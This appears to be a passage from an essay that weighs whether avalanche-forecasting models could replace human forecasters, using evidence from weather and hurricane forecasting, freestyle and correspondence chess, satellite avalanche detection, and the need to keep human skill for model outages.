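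If the proposal succeeds, it would replace people in making the estimate but keep them for other steps. A forecaster who explains a program's estimate to a road official may do valuable work without making the estimate more accurate.

### How weather forecasters lost their lead

Techel and colleagues compare this change to one that weather forecasting has already gone through. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) measured how much American government forecasters improved on computer models. For rain, the measure was the threat score. Out of all the places and days where at least an inch of rain in 24 hours was forecast or fell, this is the share where it was both forecast and fell.

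Between 1993 and 2012, the main American global model's score for the first forecast day rose from 0.14 to 0.25. The forecasters stayed 20% to 40% ahead of it and of another American model. At its long-term rate of improvement, the model would have needed about 13 years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. A similar calculation for 2001 gave 14 years, so the model had hardly caught up in over a decade. This makes sense if forecasters start from the model's output, because a better model also gives them a better starting point.

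Human forecasters' lead over the stronger European model was only 5% to 15%, though it nearly doubled in five years. For maximum temperature, their advantage over statistically corrected model output shrank over 30 years, then grew again to about 5% in the last seven.

These comparisons used single models, but Novak and colleagues also tested the forecasters against a program that combined several models, corrected their typical errors and adjusted the result to the terrain. In 2012 its rain forecasts were about as good as the forecasters', and it finished the first day's forecast an hour earlier. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of the European model's many runs was significantly better than the human forecast. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, by Baars, Mass and Albright, reports that combinations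 of corrected model forecasts were already doing particularly well against people in forecasting contests by 1997.

The weather service has since acted on such results. According to *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* (Manikin and Rudack, 2026), an automated blend is now the official gridded forecast for days 4 to 7 in the mainland United States, and people make only minor edits. Local offices still edit the blend for days 0 to 3, but the service intends to pursue a national process there too. The version scheduled for April 2026 added two AI weather models to the blend's inputs.

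Techel and colleagues compared the Swiss forecasters with three avalanche models one at a time, whereas the American forecasters lost their lead to a corrected combination of models. Combining the Swiss models might also give better forecasts than any one of them, so the existing comparison may overstate how much people add.

But avalanche forecasters get much less feedback than weather forecasters. The American blend typically uses each model's errors over the past 60 to 120 days to correct it and decide its weight. If avalanches reach a road on 1% of mornings, a 60-day period includes an average of 0.6 such mornings, and a program can learn almost nothing from that. Where no reliable measurements exist, as with visibility, the blend's developers asked forecasters and researchers to choose the weights. An avalanche service might have to do the same, because no instrument measures the danger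 level.

Having so few avalanches to learn from slows the replacement of people by models, but it doesn't show that people are better, since they also learn little from 0.6 avalanches. The stakes also differ between forecasting the weather and deciding whether to close a road. Forecasters can update next Thursday's temperature several times before Thursday, while a bus may pass under the slope ten minutes after the official decides to leave the road open.

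### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasts are closer to avalanche warnings in their stakes, because people use them to decide whether to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare its official forecasts with the available models, including one from Google DeepMind:

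| 2025 season | Storm's path | Wind strength |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better 12 to 72 hours ahead | Official forecast best at 12 and 96 hours, about level with DeepMind at other times |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind better 48 to 120 hours ahead | Official forecast among the best throughout; DeepMind the best single model only up to 48 hours |

The forecasters had access to model output, so this again compares people using models with a model alone. Where DeepMind's model did better, copying it would have made their forecasts more accurate, but they couldn't have known that before its first season. Luck usually helps explain which of many models does best in a single year, though it is a less convincing explanation when the same model does well in two oceans.

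The National Weather Service still advises the public to focus on the official forecast, which it says outperforms any individual model over many storms. The center's results for 2023 to 2025 mostly support this for the Atlantic, but the new model was available in only one of those seasons. The official forecasts also changed less from one update to the next than those of several leading models. This helps people plan evacuations, although a program could also smooth its forecasts.

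Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 2026 DeepMind's model was keeping pace with the official forecasts of wind strength, but a program called HCCA was ahead of both. HCCA combines other models according to their past performance and tries to correct their biases. A program that combines models may therefore beat the forecasters even if no single model does.

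An AI model can forecast one thing well and another badly. The European AI model did about as well as DeepMind's on storm paths in 2025, but Local 10 reports that its forecasts of wind strength were worse than a simple reference based on past storms. An avalanche service should therefore test a model on each kind of avalanche separately before letting it produce the whole forecast.

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast afterwards against the storm's track and estimated strength, because the forecast doesn't affect the storm. A road service that blasts an avalanche slope loses the chance to check its forecast, because the blasting changes the slope.

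### Chess teams and chess programs

Those who expect cooperation between people and computers to last have often cited freestyle chess, in which players may use any programs they like. Teams of people and programs competed in eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 analysis by computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compared their play with that of programs alone.

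Regan used a later, stronger program to judge the moves in 850 performances by teams and about as many by programs from the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for matching the later program's moves, but they did slightly worse than the programs on two measures of how serious their errors were. So the evidence that teams had an advantage was mixed even in their best years. A cleaner test would have had the same program play many games with and without its human partner.

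In 2013, many people still believed that a person and a chess program together were stronger than a program alone, provided the person knew what he was doing. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on an economics blog, repeated this claim and discussed the possibility that the advantage would soon end. The next year, a team led by Anson Williams won a tournament of 30 freestyle players, as The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports. The win shows some skill in using programs, but it doesn't show that the team would have beaten its own programs playing alone.

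People also made mistakes that programs wouldn't have. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games spoiled by input errors. In one, a player entered the wrong rook move and let his opponent keep the queen. A road service that adds a person to a reliable system has to count this kind of error too.

Marginal Revolution's later post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) treats the question as settled. People in freestyle chess had mostly decided which program to follow when programs disagreed. The post explains that programs had for years been too strong for it to make sense for people to choose. New programs that work on different principles have made choosing worthwhile again, but another program now does it, much as HCCA does with hurricane models. Where there is enough feedback, a program can learn to choose between models, so people who stop making estimates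 may not keep that job.

In correspondence chess, where players have days to consider a move and may use computers, people now make little difference. The 33rd world championship final, which lasted from November 2022 to August 2025, had 126 draws and ten wins, all ten because one of the players had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). By contrast, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship by three points, before there were strong programs.

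Every player could use a program, so the draws don't show whether a program alone would have done as well. If perfect play leads to a draw, there may have been no room left for anyone to do better. Overall, the evidence suggests that people's contribution became negligible some time after 2013, but not exactly when.

Chess is an unusually favourable case for replacing human judgement. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can learn from the results of millions of practice games. Mistakes only lose games, so the program can be tested without waiting for a disaster. Most importantly, the human partner has no private information like the kind the official can get by calling a plough driver. Chess therefore supports replacing the official's second opinion more than ignoring what she knows.

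### When sensors replace observers

Private information can also become available to a program. The plough driver could enter his report in an app, or a radar could detect the slide before he sees it. Satellites could detect avalanches across whole mountain ranges. *Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations*, a Norwegian study from September 2026, uses simulated snowpack data to predict the avalanches that satellites detect.

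Its model uses five days of simulated snow conditions to predict the next day's avalanche activity. The activity measure gives more weight to larger areas of debris and accounts for how much terrain avalanches could reach.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the activity seen by satellite when averaged over the whole region and over six days. For individual 20 by 20 km squares, the correlation was 0.55. In the most active period, at the end of March 2020, the model predicted only 60% of the activity that the satellites recorded.

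These figures may be too favourable. They come from a single training run on four winters, and the researchers used the fifth, their test winter, to decide when to stop training and which version to keep. The researchers also left out squares where the satellites had detected nothing all winter, although a warning service would need forecasts for those too.

The satellites are a poor substitute for a phone call reporting an avalanche. With two of them, each place typically gets a new image every six days, so the images don't show exactly when an avalanche fell. Small, dry or loose avalanches may not show up. The images can already provide a better record for training and testing models, but the official at six in the morning can't rely on them to find out that a slope avalanched an hour ago.

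Private information will therefore probably shrink unevenly. A road with its own radar may soon need few observers to report large avalanches. But as Techel and colleagues point out, detection systems don't record the slopes that people cross without triggering anything. A radar on one road also doesn't show that the village's other road is blocked.

In Switzerland, about 80 observers and members of local avalanche commissions send in daily reports. A service that dismissed them because its model was doing well would lose much of the evidence it needs to notice when the model gets worse.

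### Do people do better in unfamiliar conditions?

A model trained on past winters may fail in a winter unlike any of them. People may cope better because they can reason about causes. Jascourt, from the US weather service's training division, argues that forecasters will still find chances to correct forecasts substantially, for example by noticing that a model's estimate of the current weather doesn't match the observations. This is plausible, but we need to know how often such corrections help.

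Novak and colleagues found that when forecasters changed a statistical temperature forecast by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Small changes reduced the error by only about 5%. So the forecasters seem to have recognised some cases where the statistical forecast was badly wrong. But the program they were correcting was not the best available, and for very heavy rain they did no better than the corrected combination of models.

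The hurricane forecasters have a stronger record. Cangialosi and colleagues studied storms whose winds strengthened by at least 30 knots within 24 hours, which models often fail to predict. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts detected more of these cases than the models did, and scored better even when false alarms counted. However, most of this period came before DeepMind's model. In the eastern Pacific, some models also had smaller errors than the official forecasts at longer range.

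Rapid strengthening is also rare but not new. It happened 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025, so both forecasters and programs have many examples to learn from. They have no close examples for a storm unlike anything on record. The hurricane specialist James Franklin explained to Michigan Public (2025) that AI models such as DeepMind's use patterns in past records, not physics. They could therefore fail with extreme storms. For Hurricane Melissa, which reached the highest category in 2025, NOAA, the agency that runs the hurricane center, found that DeepMind's forecasts of its path were as good as the official ones or slightly better. This one case doesn't settle the matter, because an extremely strong storm can still follow a familiar path.

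Forecasters sometimes know in advance when a program will fail. The American blend corrects temperatures using errors from recent weeks. When the first heat wave of the year arrives, it may apply a correction learned in late winter and make an already hot forecast even hotter. A forecaster who knows this can lower the forecast temperature. But once people can describe a failure this clearly, engineers can try to fix it, so the forecaster's advantage may not last. The blend's good average record can also hide such cases. In *National Blend of Models Update and Performance during High-Impact Events*, Sims, Young and colleagues (2020) warn that the blend may not be the best guidance for an individual event.

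Unfamiliar conditions can also mislead people. In 2017, the Longyearbyen forecasters relied on where avalanches had started before, much as a statistical model does.

A changing climate may cause the same difficulty for forecasters and models. If rain falls on deep snow more often in midwinter, a model trained on the past twenty years will have few examples, and a forecaster with ten years' experience will have seen even fewer. Her understanding of what water does to a weak layer may help her in new weather, but the SNOWPACK simulation also represents physical processes. A service could test whether forecasters or the model handle unfamiliar conditions better by comparing their event ratios on only the past days least like the model's training data.

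### Keeping skill for emergencies

A simpler argument for keeping human forecasters is that a model can be unavailable. Techel and colleagues had no next-day predictions from the danger-level model for December 2023 and January 2024, because engineers were rebuilding the system that supplies them. A forecaster who is somewhat less accurate than the model is still much better than no forecast for those two months.

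An official who relies on a program's estimates still needs to be able to make a judgement without them. Suppose the program fails badly on one morning in 200, and a road service makes decisions on 100 mornings each winter. If four officials share the work equally, each sees a serious failure about once in eight winters and approves about 199 estimates that need no correction in between. By the time an official has to act on her own, she may have forgotten how, and a newer colleague may never have learned.

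Novak and colleagues cite a warning by the meteorologist Lance Bosart that automation may weaken forecasters' ability to recognise when they should depart from a model. They don't measure this loss, and the laboratory evidence on skill comes from people who failed to learn a task rather than experts who forgot one. Their own results offer some hope. The forecasters' lead over the European rain model grew, which suggests that people can learn to improve on a good program. Novak and colleagues recommend that forecasters start from the best guidance, change it only when confidence is high, and get quick feedback on whether their changes helped.

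This should make people better at correcting a program, but it doesn't teach them to work without one. An official who always starts from the program's estimate gets no practice at building her own from snow depths, wind records and phone calls. If the service wants her to cover outages, it has to make her forecast without the program occasionally. Each week it could hide the estimate from one official until she has written her own, while a colleague uses the program to decide about the road. Between them, the officials would get 15 or 20 practice forecasts each winter. They could also practise on old storms, including ones in which the program failed.

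The service should then compare these forecasts with inexpensive alternatives it could use during an outage, such as repeating the previous day's estimate or running a simpler program on a separate computer. If the officials do better, the service has a reason to keep paying for their practice, even in winters when the main program never fails. Otherwise, a backup program would be a better safeguard than people who are out of practice.
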